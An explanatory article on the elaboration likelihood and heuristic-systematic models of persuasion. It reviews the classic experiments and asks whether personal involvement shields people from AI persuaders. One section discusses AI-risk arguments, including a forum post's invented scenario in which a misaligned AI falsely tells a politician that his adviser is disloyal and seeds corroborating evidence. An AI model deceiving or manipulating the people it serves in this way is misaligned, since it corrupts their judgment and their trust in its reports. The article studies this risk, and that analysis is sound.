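# Dual-process models of persuasion and whether personal involvement protects people from AI persuaders

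## What are dual-process models of persuasion, and why do they matter for AI?

Dual-process models of persuasion are psychological theories of how messages change people's minds. They start from the observation that people sometimes judge a message by thinking about its arguments and sometimes by easier cues, such as who is speaking or how long the list of reasons is. The models try to predict which will happen and what kind of change will follow. The two best-known models, which psychologists developed from the late 1970s onward, are Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model.

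The models matter for AI because they seem to imply a limit on what a clever persuader can do. If people look closely at whatever matters to them, tricks should persuade them mostly about things that don't matter to them.

### One advertisement, two readers

A magazine advertisement for a family car might show a famous racing driver leaning on the bonnet, with a mountain road behind. Under the picture are twelve statements about fuel consumption, crash tests, the warranty and so on. One reader is going to buy a car next week, while another cycles to work and has no plans to own one.

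The buyer's *attitude* to the car is her overall evaluation of it, which a researcher would usually measure by asking her to rate it on a scale. *Persuasion* is a change in that attitude caused by a message. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) define persuasion this way in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* and use "influence" for a change from any cause. If the buyer thought less of the car because a friend's car of the same model broke down on the motorway, that would be influence but not persuasion.

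She has a reason to read the twelve statements, and as she reads she compares them with what she already knows, such as her present car's fuel figure or a rival's warranty. This is *elaboration*, the amount of thought a person gives to the content that bears on the issue. It ranges from none to working through every argument. If she spends five minutes wondering whether the racing driver really likes the car or just wants the fee, Petty and Cacioppo would not count that as elaboration, because she is not thinking about the car's merits.

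*Argument quality* is how far the twelve statements evoke favourable rather than unfavourable thoughts in people who think about them. It depends on readers' reactions, so a strong argument can rest on false statements. Petty and Cacioppo note that experimenters can choose topics for which they can write strong arguments, even if they have to fabricate the information. A buyer who carefully studies invented crash-test figures has met a strong argument and will come away with a false belief. This matters a good deal for AI persuaders, which can produce plausible figures on demand.

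The cyclist glances at the page and turns it. He may still like the car a little more, because he admires the driver or because twelve reasons sounds like a lot. The driver's fame and the length of the list are acting as *cues*, features that can sway people's judgment even when they don't scrutinize the content.

The two readers differ in *involvement*, which is how much the issue matters to them personally. The buyer is involved because the outcome affects her money and her safety. She could also be involved because of her values, if she objected to petrol cars on principle, or because she cared about the impression her car would make on her colleagues.

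Involvement gives people a motive to think, but they also need the ability. A buyer reading in a noisy waiting room, or one who doesn't know what a torque figure means, may want to weigh the statements but be unable to. According to Petty and Cacioppo, this buyer may have to rely on cues, such as the credibility of the source, despite caring a great deal.

The car advertisement is modeled on a cigarette advertisement that Petty and Cacioppo invented, which shows a couple on horseback in majestic mountains above a list of twenty reasons to prefer the brand. For smokers over fifty who worry about their health, the reasons that deal with tar content are arguments. For teenage smokers, who may care more about looking tough, the rugged scenery can also be relevant information about the product, and therefore an argument. For nonsmokers, the same parts can act as cues. The scenery might give an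 older nonsmoker a passing liking for the brand, and a teenage nonsmoker might be impressed that there are twenty reasons, whatever they are. To tell which parts of a message are arguments and which are cues, one has to know what the reader is trying to judge and how closely the reader is looking, as well as what the message contains.

In the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes change through the *central route* when people think carefully about the merits, and through the *peripheral route* when they rely on cues. Chaiken's model distinguishes *systematic processing*, the close analysis of content, from *heuristic processing*, the use of simple decision rules such as "experts are usually right", and the two can occur together. The textbook chapter *Dual Processing Models* (Rose, 2025) discusses both models alongside a more famous pair, Daniel Kahneman's fast, intuitive System 1 and slow,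 effortful System 2. These terms are related but not interchangeable, because a person on the peripheral route may be reasoning slowly and deliberately, as the buyer was when she puzzled over the driver's motives.

### The puzzle about expert sources

By the 1970s, psychologists had run persuasion experiments for several decades and gotten inconsistent results, which dual-process models were developed to explain. According to Petty and Cacioppo, nearly every variable studied had increased persuasion in some situations, made no difference in others and reduced it in still others.

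They use expertise as their example. Common sense and Aristotle would both lead us to expect people to agree more with a message when it has an expert's name on it. Kelman and Hovland found roughly that in 1953, but Rhine and Severance found no effect in 1970, and Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt reported in 1978 that the more credible source was less persuasive. No one could predict which of these results a new experiment would produce. Such inconsistency discouraged the field, and in 1977 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif complained of a "scanty yield" from a tremendous output of research.

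Petty and Cacioppo started from the related question of why some changes of attitude last and others fade within days. They reviewed the studies and concluded that lasting changes tended to come from thinking about the merits of the arguments, and short-lived ones from cues. This distinction could also explain why findings on expertise conflict, because it predicts that the effect of an expert's name depends on how much the reader is thinking. The name should help most with readers like the cyclist, who are not weighing the arguments and need some other basis for a view. It should do little for readers who are judging the arguments themselves, and it can hurt, for instance if it leads people to read poor arguments more closely.

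This solution is attractive but risky, because a theory in which the same variable can increase persuasion, reduce it or have no effect can fit almost any result after the fact. The theory is useful only if researchers can correctly predict how much their readers will think.

### Where AI comes in

Most of the early experiments gave everyone in a given condition the same printed text or recorded speech. A chatbot, by contrast, can change its message from one sentence to the next. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) use the two models to study conversations with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They point out that these systems are well suited to persuading people by both routes. A chatbot can supply reasons, counterarguments and explanations to users who want to think, while its fluent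 language, confident tone and polite turn-taking can serve as cues to expertise and goodwill for users who don't.

These two offerings are hard to keep apart, for the reason the cigarette advertisement illustrates. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?*, a policy article on the evidence, notes that people tend to take fluency, coherence and detail as signs of expertise. A careful reader wants to examine the figures in a detailed paragraph, while a careless reader just sees a lot of figures and assumes the writer knows the subject. Carrillo and colleagues also discuss a worry that other researchers call "cognitive surrender", in which users accept an AI's fluent output with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own reasoning.

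People who think about the long-run risks of AI have a larger worry, which is easiest to explain by starting with an optimistic argument. An *aligned* AI is, roughly, one that tries to do what its users want, while an unaligned AI pursues some other end. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future, a group of humans with aligned AI and similar resources could use a matching one to gain about as much. Suppose that people with aligned AI hold 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds the other 1 percent. If the unaligned AI grows rich by trading or builds factories, the people's AIs can do the same, so people should still end up with about 99 percent of the influence. Christiano also discusses ways the assumption might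 fail.

Persuasion looks like a case where humans can't protect themselves by copying an AI's strategy. A trading strategy works equally well for whoever copies it, but humans gain nothing by copying a strategy of talking humans out of their values, since the AI may have no comparable weakness and their own judgment is under attack. The Alignment Newsletter summarises a related imbalance described by Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety. Attack is easier than defence because the attacker has a clear objective and can check whether people have started to behave as intended, while the defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and no one has a good test for that. Refusing all outside contact would keep out the manipulation, but also everything worth hearing.

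Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, agreed that the problem was real but was not sure why it deserved special attention. He saw the deliberate corruption of values as one instance of a broader danger that competing AI systems might do terrible things to each other's owners, much as nuclear powers might. He preferred to avoid such a contest altogether, though he conceded that this seemed very hard.

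### The single-flaw advantage, and a reply

People often use a simpler argument in place of this one. It holds that a persuader needs to find only one weakness in a person, while the person has to guard against all of them. The weakness might be vanity, fear, tiredness or respect for doctors, and an AI can keep trying them one by one. We can call this supposed edge the *single-flaw advantage*.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor (2018) argues against the old computer security saying that "attackers just need one vulnerability, defenders need to be perfect". Skilled defenders consider what resources and skills a break-in requires and what the attacker would gain. They aim to make an attack take more resources than it is worth, rather than to remove every vulnerability. They can wall off parts of a system so that an intruder has to chain several vulnerabilities together.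 They can also watch for intruders, so that a single mistake by the attacker may raise the alarm.

How much of this applies to minds is debatable. In a 2026 opinion piece, written after Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, Ginis and Klein describe the human brain as another complex system full of vulnerabilities. But they note that, unlike software, a mind has no intended function, so it is much less clear what counts as exploiting it and what counts as legitimate persuasion. They add that a software break-in is usually discovered eventually, whereas people whose beliefs have shifted usually justify the shift afterwards, if they notice it at all. This second difference weakens Gaynor's point about alarms but not the one about costs.

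Dual-process models suggest that people are harder to sway with weak arguments when they care about the question. Rose gives the example of a friend who argues at length that Major League Baseball should cap team salaries. A casual fan will agree if the friend makes even a little sense, because the question deserves only about five minutes of thought. A devoted fan has thought about salary caps for years and won't be persuaded by a simple argument. The friend has found a weakness in the casual fan, but has only changed a casual fan's opinion about salary caps. If this holds generally, people are hardest to persuade about the decisions that matter, and finding a single flaw helps a persuader much less than has been argued.

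The first of the reply's two weaknesses is its assumption that people who care about a decision will scrutinise the arguments. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, imagines a busy politician whose AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is undermining him. The AI has been right before: when the politician ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state ended up paying $40 million for emergency repairs. Over a month, supporting evidence arrives from staff, a think tank and constituents, much of it traceable to AI. The politician knows the decision is important. He thinks it over and remembers times when the AI was wrong, but he remains uncertain and sides with the AI because it has the best record. The story is invented and assumes a very capable AI and no safeguards, so it isn't evidence by itself. But it is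 consistent with the elaboration likelihood model. Like the buyer who cannot read a torque figure, the politician is highly motivated but has no way to check the claim, and it comes from a source he finds very credible.

The other weakness is that persuaders can influence how much attention people pay. Rose observes that most advertisers prefer people to be in the peripheral mode, so they use images and associations and leave out facts; a perfume commercial hardly ever mentions the smell. Ginis and Klein describe overload as a tactic used in many kinds of manipulation. Flooding people with fear and outrage about a few topics leaves them less time and energy for others. An AI that talks with someone every day would have more chances than any billboard to wear down their attention or offer to do the thinking for them.

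We therefore need evidence on whether the persuader's advantage shrinks when a decision matters to the person making it, and whether an AI can lower the attention that would otherwise protect them.

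## How does the elaboration likelihood model explain persuasion?

Petty and Cacioppo published the full version of their model in 1986 as seven postulates. The first is that people want their attitudes to be correct. No attitude to a tax or a car is correct in an absolute sense, so people judge their attitudes by their own standards, which vary. One common standard is whether other people agree.

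People want their opinions to be right, but they don't study every message because there are too many and thinking takes time. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* gives a hypothetical example in which the US Treasury secretary proposes a package of tax increases and reforms. One man goes to the library, talks to tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new system. Two other people also want to be right but form their opinions without much work. One supports the package because the secretary seems credible, and the other rejects it because they find any tax increase unacceptable.

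### Motivation and ability

The *elaboration likelihood* of a situation is the probability that a person in it will think about the content of the message. It depends on both motivation and ability, as it did for the car buyer. Motivation also varies with personality, because some people enjoy thinking more than others do. Psychologists call this trait *need for cognition*.

Someone who could judge a message but doesn't care about it will think little about it when she hears it. If the topic becomes important to her later, she can still consider the arguments, but only from memory. Petty and Cacioppo point out that people may remember the arguments for their own side better, or remember mainly the weak arguments against it, in which case her later thinking will be heavily biased.

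People can think hard without elaborating. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and, like people on the central route, relates each question to what he knows about the subject. The other hasn't, so like people on the peripheral route he falls back on a rule, such as that answer (a) is seldom correct. He may think quite hard, but he is thinking about exams in general.

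The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most people who hear a message fall somewhere between them. The model predicts that the less motivated or able these people are to scrutinise the arguments, the more their attitudes depend on cues relative to arguments. Under the model, a cue can still influence someone who is paying attention, but it should account for less of what she ends up thinking.

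### Careful thought can be biased

The model also distinguishes relatively objective thinking from relatively biased thinking. A couple looking for their first mortgage want the best loan and don't mind which bank offers it, so they have a reason to weigh the evidence impartially. Parents trying to decide whether their children are delinquents find one possible answer threatening. They may think about it for just as long as the couple think about mortgages, but they are likely to produce thoughts that favour the less threatening answer.

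Bias can come from ability as well as from motive. Someone who has spent years reading one side of a debate will find it easy to criticise the other side, even if she is trying to be fair. Petty and Cacioppo think purely objective or purely biased thinking may be rare. A person who thinks about the merits of an argument is on the central route even if her thinking is biased, so taking that route does not guarantee that she will reach the truth.

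The distinction gives researchers a way to measure how much people are thinking. Examining a message objectively should make its good arguments look better and its bad arguments look worse. So researchers write a strong version and a weak version of the same message, and measure the difference in people's attitudes after reading them. A larger difference suggests that people thought more about the arguments.

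### The exam experiment

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports the best-known test of the model. The researchers told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university's new chancellor wanted ideas for policy changes, and that various people had recorded statements for possible use on campus radio. The students' supposed job was to rate the recordings for broadcast quality. Every student heard the same man argue that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before they could graduate.

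The experimenters varied three things. Half the students read that the changes would come the following year, so they might have to take the exam themselves. The others read that the changes would come in ten years, long after they had left. Half heard strong arguments, which relied on statistics and other data, such as a claim that such exams had reversed a decline in standardised test scores at other universities. The others heard weak arguments, which relied more on opinion and anecdote, such as a story about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Half the students learned that the statement came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor of education, and half that it came from a class at a local high school.

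Both versions contained eight arguments and took the same time to hear. The experimenters had tested the arguments on other students, and used those that evoked mostly favourable thoughts for the strong version and those that evoked mostly counterarguments for the weak one. It would therefore be unsurprising if the strong version persuaded students who thought about it. The model adds the prediction that the strong version's advantage will shrink among students who don't care.

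The table shows each group's average attitude to the exam. The scores are standardised, so zero is the average for everyone in the study and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Exam would start | Arguments | Princeton-chaired commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

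The results fit the model's prediction. Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 on this scale, while the commission was more persuasive than the high-school class by only about 0.1. Among students who would be gone by then, the argument gap was about 0.3 and the source gap was about 0.7.

The statistical support for this pattern is weaker than its neatness suggests. The model predicts interactions, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. The interaction between involvement and argument quality had an F value of 6.05, and the one between involvement and expertise had an F value of 3.92. F compares the size of an effect with the random variation between people, and in a study of this size it has to exceed about 3.91 to meet the usual threshold for significance. The finding that an expert's name matters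 more to uninvolved people therefore barely reached significance. The two interactions explain roughly 4 percent and 3 percent of the variation in attitudes that the study's other effects don't explain. By the same measure, argument quality explains about 13 percent and expertise about 11 percent when we ignore involvement.

Another 18 students gave their opinion of the exam without hearing any message, and their average was −0.18. The experimenters recruited this group about two years later, after the journal's reviewers asked for it. Only two of the eight groups in the table differed reliably from this group, and both were involved students who had heard strong arguments. Uninvolved students who heard from the commission were somewhat more favourable than students who heard nothing, but the difference could have been due to chance. The effect of expertise may have arisen partly because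 students turned against a proposal made by high-school pupils.

Involvement in this experiment was also fairly mild. When asked how likely the university was to bring in the exam while they were still there, the students who were meant to feel involved averaged 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 11, and the rest averaged 2.7. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, which describes a later experiment, mentions in its abstract that researchers had questioned whether people in earlier studies of this kind were highly involved.

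### Arguments that make a speaker look expert

The experimenters also asked students to rate how qualified the author was to speak on the topic, regardless of what they thought of his message. The average rating was 6.8 out of 11 among students told that the message came from the Princeton professor and 5.7 among those told that it came from the high-school class. It was 7.6 among students who heard strong arguments and 4.9 among those who heard weak ones. Argument quality therefore affected the ratings more than twice as much as the author's credentials did.

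In the model, argument quality affects attitudes through thinking about the issue, while expertise can affect them without it. But a student might notice that the speaker has a lot of statistics, conclude that he must know what he is talking about, and agree with him for that reason. Her attitude would then depend on the strength of the arguments even though she had never considered whether the exam was a good idea. The experiment can't fully distinguish her from a student who weighed each argument, which makes the results harder to interpret.

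Students who remembered more arguments did not agree more with the speaker. On average, students recalled 4.2 of the strong arguments and 3.2 of the weak ones, and involvement made no difference to how many they recalled. The uninvolved students had apparently heard and remembered the arguments about as well as the involved students, but if the model is right, they had not evaluated them.

### Razors and famous athletes

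*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) reports a second well-known experiment, which tested whether the same pattern would appear when people judged a product instead of an exam imposed by a university. The researchers gave 160 Missouri undergraduates a booklet of twelve magazine advertisements. The sixth was for a fictitious product, Edge disposable razors.

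To create involvement, the experimenters offered everyone a free gift. Some students learned that they would choose a brand of disposable razor and that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The others learned that they would choose a brand of toothpaste and that Edge was being tested only on the East Coast.

The strong advertisement described the razor as "scientifically designed" and said, among other things, that it had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak one described it as "designed for beauty" and said that it floated in water with a minimum of rust and "can only be used once but will be memorable". Students saw these claims next to photographs of either a well-known golfer and a well-known tennis player or ordinary middle-aged people from Bakersfield, California.

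The students rated the razor on scales from −4 to +4. Among those about to choose a razor, strong reasons raised ratings by about 3.1 points compared with weak ones, and the athletes made no significant difference. Among those about to choose toothpaste, strong reasons raised ratings by about 0.9 points and the athletes by about 1.1. The 0.9-point difference was significant, so the uninvolved students had not ignored the reasons. The interaction between involvement and argument quality (F = 18.47) was much more convincing than its counterpart in the exam experiment. The interaction between involvement and endorser was again smaller (F = 5.94).

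Students who were choosing a razor recognised and liked the athletes at least as much as the other students did, but didn't let this affect their view of the razor. All the students could take as long as they wanted on each page. This is evidence against the explanation that limited attention, rather than motivation, was responsible, and that students who concentrated on the reasons had no attention left for the photographs.

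A more direct measure of thinking did not support the model. The experimenters asked students to list what they had thought while looking at the Edge advertisement. Students listed only 1.18 thoughts about the product on average, and neither involvement nor anything else the experimenters varied affected the result. Petty and colleagues blame the timing, because the students listed their thoughts only after seeing all twelve advertisements. That is plausible, but it leaves the pattern of attitudes as the only evidence of extra thinking in this experiment.

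### Counting the arguments

In both experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the strong and weak messages the same number of arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had compared messages with different numbers of arguments, and Petty and his colleagues objected that people can be impressed by a long list of arguments without thinking about any of them.

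Petty and Cacioppo tested this idea in 1984, again using the senior exam. According to the Rotman School of Management, undergraduates read an editorial with three or nine arguments, either weak or strong, on a policy that involved them a lot or a little. *Top 10 reasons* gives examples of the arguments. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams, while a weak one was that requiring graduate students but not undergraduates to take such exams was analogous to racial discrimination.

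When the exam was ten years away, students' attitudes depended on the number of arguments but not their quality. When it was due the following year, quality mattered, and number had no effect on average. A Japanese summary of the experiment, *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (roughly, "let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number"), reports that extra arguments made the involved students more favourable if the arguments were strong, but less favourable if they were weak. A careful reader treats each additional weak argument as another reason to doubt the proposal.

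Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe the students who preferred nine arguments to three as "apparently" following a simple rule. The rule would be something like "the more arguments, the better", but the caution is sensible because no one observed students applying it. Petty and Cacioppo inferred it because students responded to the length of the message and not to the quality of its arguments.

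Outside such an experiment, it is hard to know why a longer message has worked. The Rotman School also describes a study in which mock jurors read one, four or seven arguments from each side of a criminal case. The more arguments the prosecution had, the guiltier they found the defendant. Pozharliev (2025) explains in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm‐Generated Content Effectiveness* that extra arguments can persuade either because they give people more information to consider or because people assume that more is better. The jurors may have been persuaded in either or both of these ways.

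### How one variable can play several roles

According to the model's *multiple roles* postulate, any feature of a message, speaker or setting can affect attitudes in several ways. The number of arguments is one example. A feature can be a cue for some people and an argument for others, like the scenery in the cigarette advertisement. It can also bias people's thoughts in a favourable or unfavourable direction, or change how much they think.

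The role a feature plays in persuasion depends largely on how much the person is already inclined to think about the message. When people are inclined to think very little, the feature can only be a cue. When they are already thinking hard, they will examine the feature as an argument if it is relevant, and it may affect how they interpret everything else. Its effect on the amount of thinking should be greatest in between, when people haven't decided whether the message is worth their time and an expert's name might persuade them that it is.

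Petty and Cacioppo came across the argument role partly by accident. In 1980, before the razor experiment, they ran a similar one with shampoo and varied how attractive the people in the advertisement were. They expected looks to matter only to students who weren't interested in the product, but looks mattered just as much to the students who were. Looking back, they suggested that an endorser's appearance, and especially her hair, is evidence about a shampoo.

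This explanation is reasonable, but Petty and Cacioppo reached it after seeing the result, and the model would have fitted either result. The razor experiment was a better test because Petty and his colleagues first checked that most people considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to the merits of a disposable razor, which committed them to calling fame a cue before they saw its effect.

The same feature can also increase thinking in some people and reduce it in others. In another 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker added rhetorical questions to a message. The questions made uninvolved people think more about the content, but disrupted the thinking of involved people, who would otherwise have thought about it a lot.

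Tone of voice is a more recent example. English speakers tend to lower their pitch at the end of a statement and raise it at the end of a question, so falling pitch makes a speaker sound confident. In 2019, Guyer, Fabrigar and colleagues digitally altered a recording about phosphate-based laundry detergent so that the speaker's sentences ended with a falling or a rising pitch. The falling pitch was more persuasive whether or not people were in a position to think carefully, but for different reasons. People who were thinking little took the confident voice as a cue. When people were thinking a lot, the confident voice biased their thoughts in favour of the message.

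In *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion*, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) studied persuasion under moderate personal involvement. They played 277 students at a university in Madrid a recorded message in favour of a tax on junk food. To keep involvement moderate, they said only that some provinces in Spain were considering the tax, and left it unclear whether the students would have to pay it. They changed the pitch of only the last word in 12 of the 22 sentences.

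A confident voice increased the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, whereas a simple cue would have helped both equally. On a seven-point scale, strong arguments beat weak ones by 0.82 when the voice fell, which sounds confident, and by 0.21 when it rose. In a second experiment, 321 Canadian students heard about a plan to let students work for their tuition, and the gaps were 1.57 and 0.71. There the confident voice helped the speaker with strong arguments and hurt the one with weak arguments. Of the thoughts that students listed afterwards, 76 percent were relevant to the message when the voice fell and 67 percent when it rose. People seem to have given a confident speaker more attention, which makes weak arguments less persuasive.

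The effect is small and somewhat fragile. In the first experiment, the interaction accounts for about 2 percent of the variation, on the same measure used above for the exam experiment. In a third experiment, with 447 British online workers, the interaction appeared when the experimenters altered three quarters of the sentences but not when they altered one quarter. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues did not preregister any of the experiments, so there is no public record of their predictions beforehand. They also report a fourth study, originally left unreported, in which the interaction wasn't significant, though it remains significant when they combine all four. None of the three main experiments included people who were thinking very little or very hard, so the claim that voice plays a different role at each level of thinking depends on comparing these experiments with the separate detergent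 study.

### Why careful thought should have lasting effects

According to the model's final postulate, attitude changes that come mostly from thinking about the arguments should last longer, hold up better when someone argues the other side, and predict behaviour better than changes that come mostly from cues.

Petty and Cacioppo give two kinds of reason for this, one of which concerns memory. A person who evaluates eight arguments for an exam has to recall what she already knows about exams, compare each argument with it, and fit the new information in. In doing so, she goes over her view of exams many times and connects it to much else that she believes, so a month later she can easily recall both her opinion and her reasons for it. A person who agreed because a professor said so may have thought about exams only once, to note that an expert was in favour. If another expert is against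 the exam, he has no other reason to keep his view.

The other reason is that people who have worked through an issue may notice that they have done so and trust their conclusion more. They will then be slower to give it up and readier to act on it. This could happen even if their thinking was poor, because the confidence comes from their sense of having thought about the issue.

The prediction compares two people who have heard the same message and changed their minds by the same amount. Petty and Cacioppo accept that a cue might still produce a lasting attitude if it is repeated enough, and they think this is why advertisers and political campaigns keep reminding people of the same face or slogan.

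The razor experiment offers some evidence about behaviour, but only through buying intentions, because no one had a chance to buy the razor. The athletes improved uninvolved students' opinion of the razor but had no effect on whether students said they would buy it. Strong arguments improved both. Attitudes and buying intentions were also more closely related among involved students, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.36 for the uninvolved. The postulate predicts this pattern, though the difference between the correlations fell just short of statistical significance. The exam and razor experiments didn't test whether attitudes last, because the students gave their opinions in the same session as they received the message.

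According to the model, attitude change through the central route lasts longer than change through peripheral cues, but it is harder to produce. It requires an audience that is willing and able to think, and arguments that leave the audience with more favourable thoughts than it had before. Persuaders often have only weak arguments, or ones too complicated for the audience to follow, so they use cues instead and have to repeat them to maintain the change.

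But a cue's effect may only need to last until the person makes a decision. Petty and Cacioppo note that once someone has bought a product or voted for a candidate, the subject matters more to her and she knows more about it, so she is more likely to think about later messages on it. That thinking could then turn a preference that began with a pleasant face into a lasting one she can defend.

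## How does the heuristic-systematic model decide how much thought is enough?

Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes many of the same predictions as the elaboration likelihood model about when people will think harder about a message. It also predicts that they will stop once they feel confident enough. People can feel confident and be wrong, so someone who cares a great deal about a decision may still stop too soon.

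### The confidence gap

Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe two principles in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*. According to the *least-effort principle*, people prefer the easier way to reach a judgment, other things being equal, so they try heuristics first. According to the *sufficiency principle*, they do more work if they want more confidence than heuristics give them. The confidence a person wants before she settles a judgment is her *sufficiency threshold*. If her actual confidence is below it, she has a confidence gap and keeps thinking until she closes it or can no longer continue.

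Chaiken and Ledgerwood don't put numbers on confidence, but some invented ones may help. Suppose a woman choosing a car is 60 out of 100 confident that a certain model is right for her, and she wants to reach 80 before she buys it. She keeps thinking because she is 20 points short. If a motoring magazine's recommendation raises her confidence to 70, she is still 10 points short and may start reading crash-test results. But if she trusts the magazine so much that its recommendation raises her confidence to 80, she stops without having examined anything about the car, even though it costs just as much as before.

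Higher stakes make her think more only if they raise her threshold above the confidence the magazine can give her. If she remembers that her children will ride in the car and now wants to reach 95, the magazine leaves her 15 points short.

Having to answer for a decision can also raise the threshold. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which business students negotiated the sale of a car. Students who expected an experienced negotiator and a psychologist to review their decisions were more likely to give up the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and they tended to reach deals better for both sides.

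The sufficiency principle also predicts that people will sometimes think hard about things that don't matter much to them, if something makes them unsure. Maheswaran and Chaiken tested this in 1991. Readers with an important task thought carefully about the message in every case, while those with an unimportant task did so only when the content clashed with what they had been led to expect. Otherwise, they relied mostly on heuristics.

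The principle could easily become circular, because we can claim that anyone who stops thinking has reached her threshold. This evidence is useful because the experimenters controlled the clash, so they could predict which unmotivated readers would think more.

Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), however, discuss evidence that people think less about a message when its source takes an unexpected side. In terms of Chaiken's model, this may be because the source seems sincere. When an oil company argues for a carbon tax, for example, people may become confident enough without reading its reasons.

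### What makes a heuristic usable

People learn heuristics from experience. Experts are right fairly often, so people come to assume that the next expert is right too. A heuristic affects a person's judgment only if she has it stored in memory, something brings it to mind, and she thinks it fits the case. Chaiken and Ledgerwood give the example of a voter who thinks equally well of Greenpeace and the National Basketball Association. On an environmental question, an endorsement from Greenpeace may make her much more confident, while one from the basketball association would not. People may apply a heuristic on purpose or without noticing.

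People who care about a question may use heuristics more selectively. In a 1998 experiment, Darke and colleagues told students that 80 percent of their peers supported a comprehensive exam, or that 80 percent opposed it, and gave them no arguments. The figure came from a poll of either 10 students or 1,000. Students who might have to take the exam were more persuaded by the large poll than by the small one. Students who would have left before the exam was introduced went along with the majority regardless of the poll's size.

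Length is another cue that people may have learned to trust, since a strong case often takes longer to make. Wood and colleagues tested this on 120 Wisconsin students who differed in how much they knew about preserving the environment. They first counted how many facts on the subject each student could list in two minutes, and how many relevant things the student had done. A week or two later, the students read three arguments against preservation. The long version of each argument had about twice as many words as the short version but essentially the same information.

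Students who had listed little were more persuaded by long arguments than short ones, but no more persuaded by strong arguments than weak ones. Students who had listed a lot were more persuaded by strong arguments, and length made no difference to them. The interaction between length and knowledge wasn't significant, so the evidence is weaker than these results suggest.

The less knowledgeable students could tell strong arguments from weak ones. When asked to rate the arguments, they gave the strong ones about 10.5 on a 15-point scale and the weak ones about 6.4, much as the other students did. But they don't seem to have used this judgment in forming their opinions.

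### Chaiken's original experiments

Chaiken published her first tests in 1980, before she had developed the idea of a threshold. She proposed that people weigh reliability against effort, because reading the arguments is a more reliable way to reach a correct opinion but following a simple rule is easier.

In the first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts expected to return for a second session to discuss an assigned topic, though no second session took place. They then read an interview with a university administrator, who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. For about half the students, the interview covered the topic they expected to discuss. A separate group of students had rated both topics as neither important nor unimportant, so involvement had to come mainly from the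 prospect of the discussion.

The administrator began by saying either that he enjoyed working with undergraduates, who were responsible and mature, or that he didn't, because they were irresponsible and immature. He then gave either six arguments or two. The table shows how far the 183 students in the analysis moved towards his position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic.

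| Students expected to discuss | Administrator | Six arguments | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same topic | Likable | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| The same topic | Unlikable | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| A different topic | Likable | 3.16 | 1.98 |
| A different topic | Unlikable | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments were on average about 1.7 points more persuasive than two, while the likable administrator was only 0.6 points more persuasive than the unlikable one. Among the other students, the differences were about 0.8 points for arguments and 1.4 for likability. Only the 1.7-point and 1.4-point differences were statistically significant.

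The crucial test is whether involvement changed the effects of arguments and likability. Neither interaction was significant (p = 0.24 and 0.25), although the results look like the pattern Chaiken predicted. If involvement did not change these effects, chance alone would produce interactions at least this large about a quarter of the time.

Other measures gave her more support. The involved students spent longer reading than the other students and remembered more of the arguments, an average of 2.4 compared with 2.0. Their opinions were also more closely related to their thoughts about the message.

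About ten days later, an interviewer telephoned the students, supposedly for a campus opinion survey. The involved students had kept their new opinions. Uninvolved students who had read the likable administrator's interview had first moved by 2.59 points, but now differed from the comparison group by only 1.65. Those who had read the unlikable administrator's interview had hardly changed their minds in the first place, so there was little change that could fade. This is some evidence that persuasion through arguments lasts longer.

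Chaiken's second experiment pitted the speaker's likability against the number of arguments. Eighty students from her own introductory course at the University of Toronto read either five arguments for a trimester system from an unlikable speaker or one from a likable speaker. The system might begin in either 1981 or 1985. This time, the interaction between the start date and the pairing of speaker and arguments was significant. When the change was years away, the likable speaker with one argument was more persuasive (4.68 points against 2.18). When it was close, the unlikable speaker with five arguments did slightly better (3.73 against 2.78), but that difference could easily have been chance.

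Petty and colleagues objected that the students might not have evaluated the arguments at all. Likability might have been the stronger cue for uninvolved students, and the length of the list the stronger cue for involved ones. The longer reading times and better recall in the first experiment make it unlikely that involved students simply counted the reasons. But the objection stands, because a student can read a list slowly and remember it well without judging whether the reasons are any good.

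It is also unclear which rule the uninvolved students followed. Chaiken had in mind a rule like "people generally agree with people they like". But students also thought the likable administrator was more expert and sincere, and among uninvolved students his perceived expertise, rather than his attractiveness, predicted how far they changed their minds.

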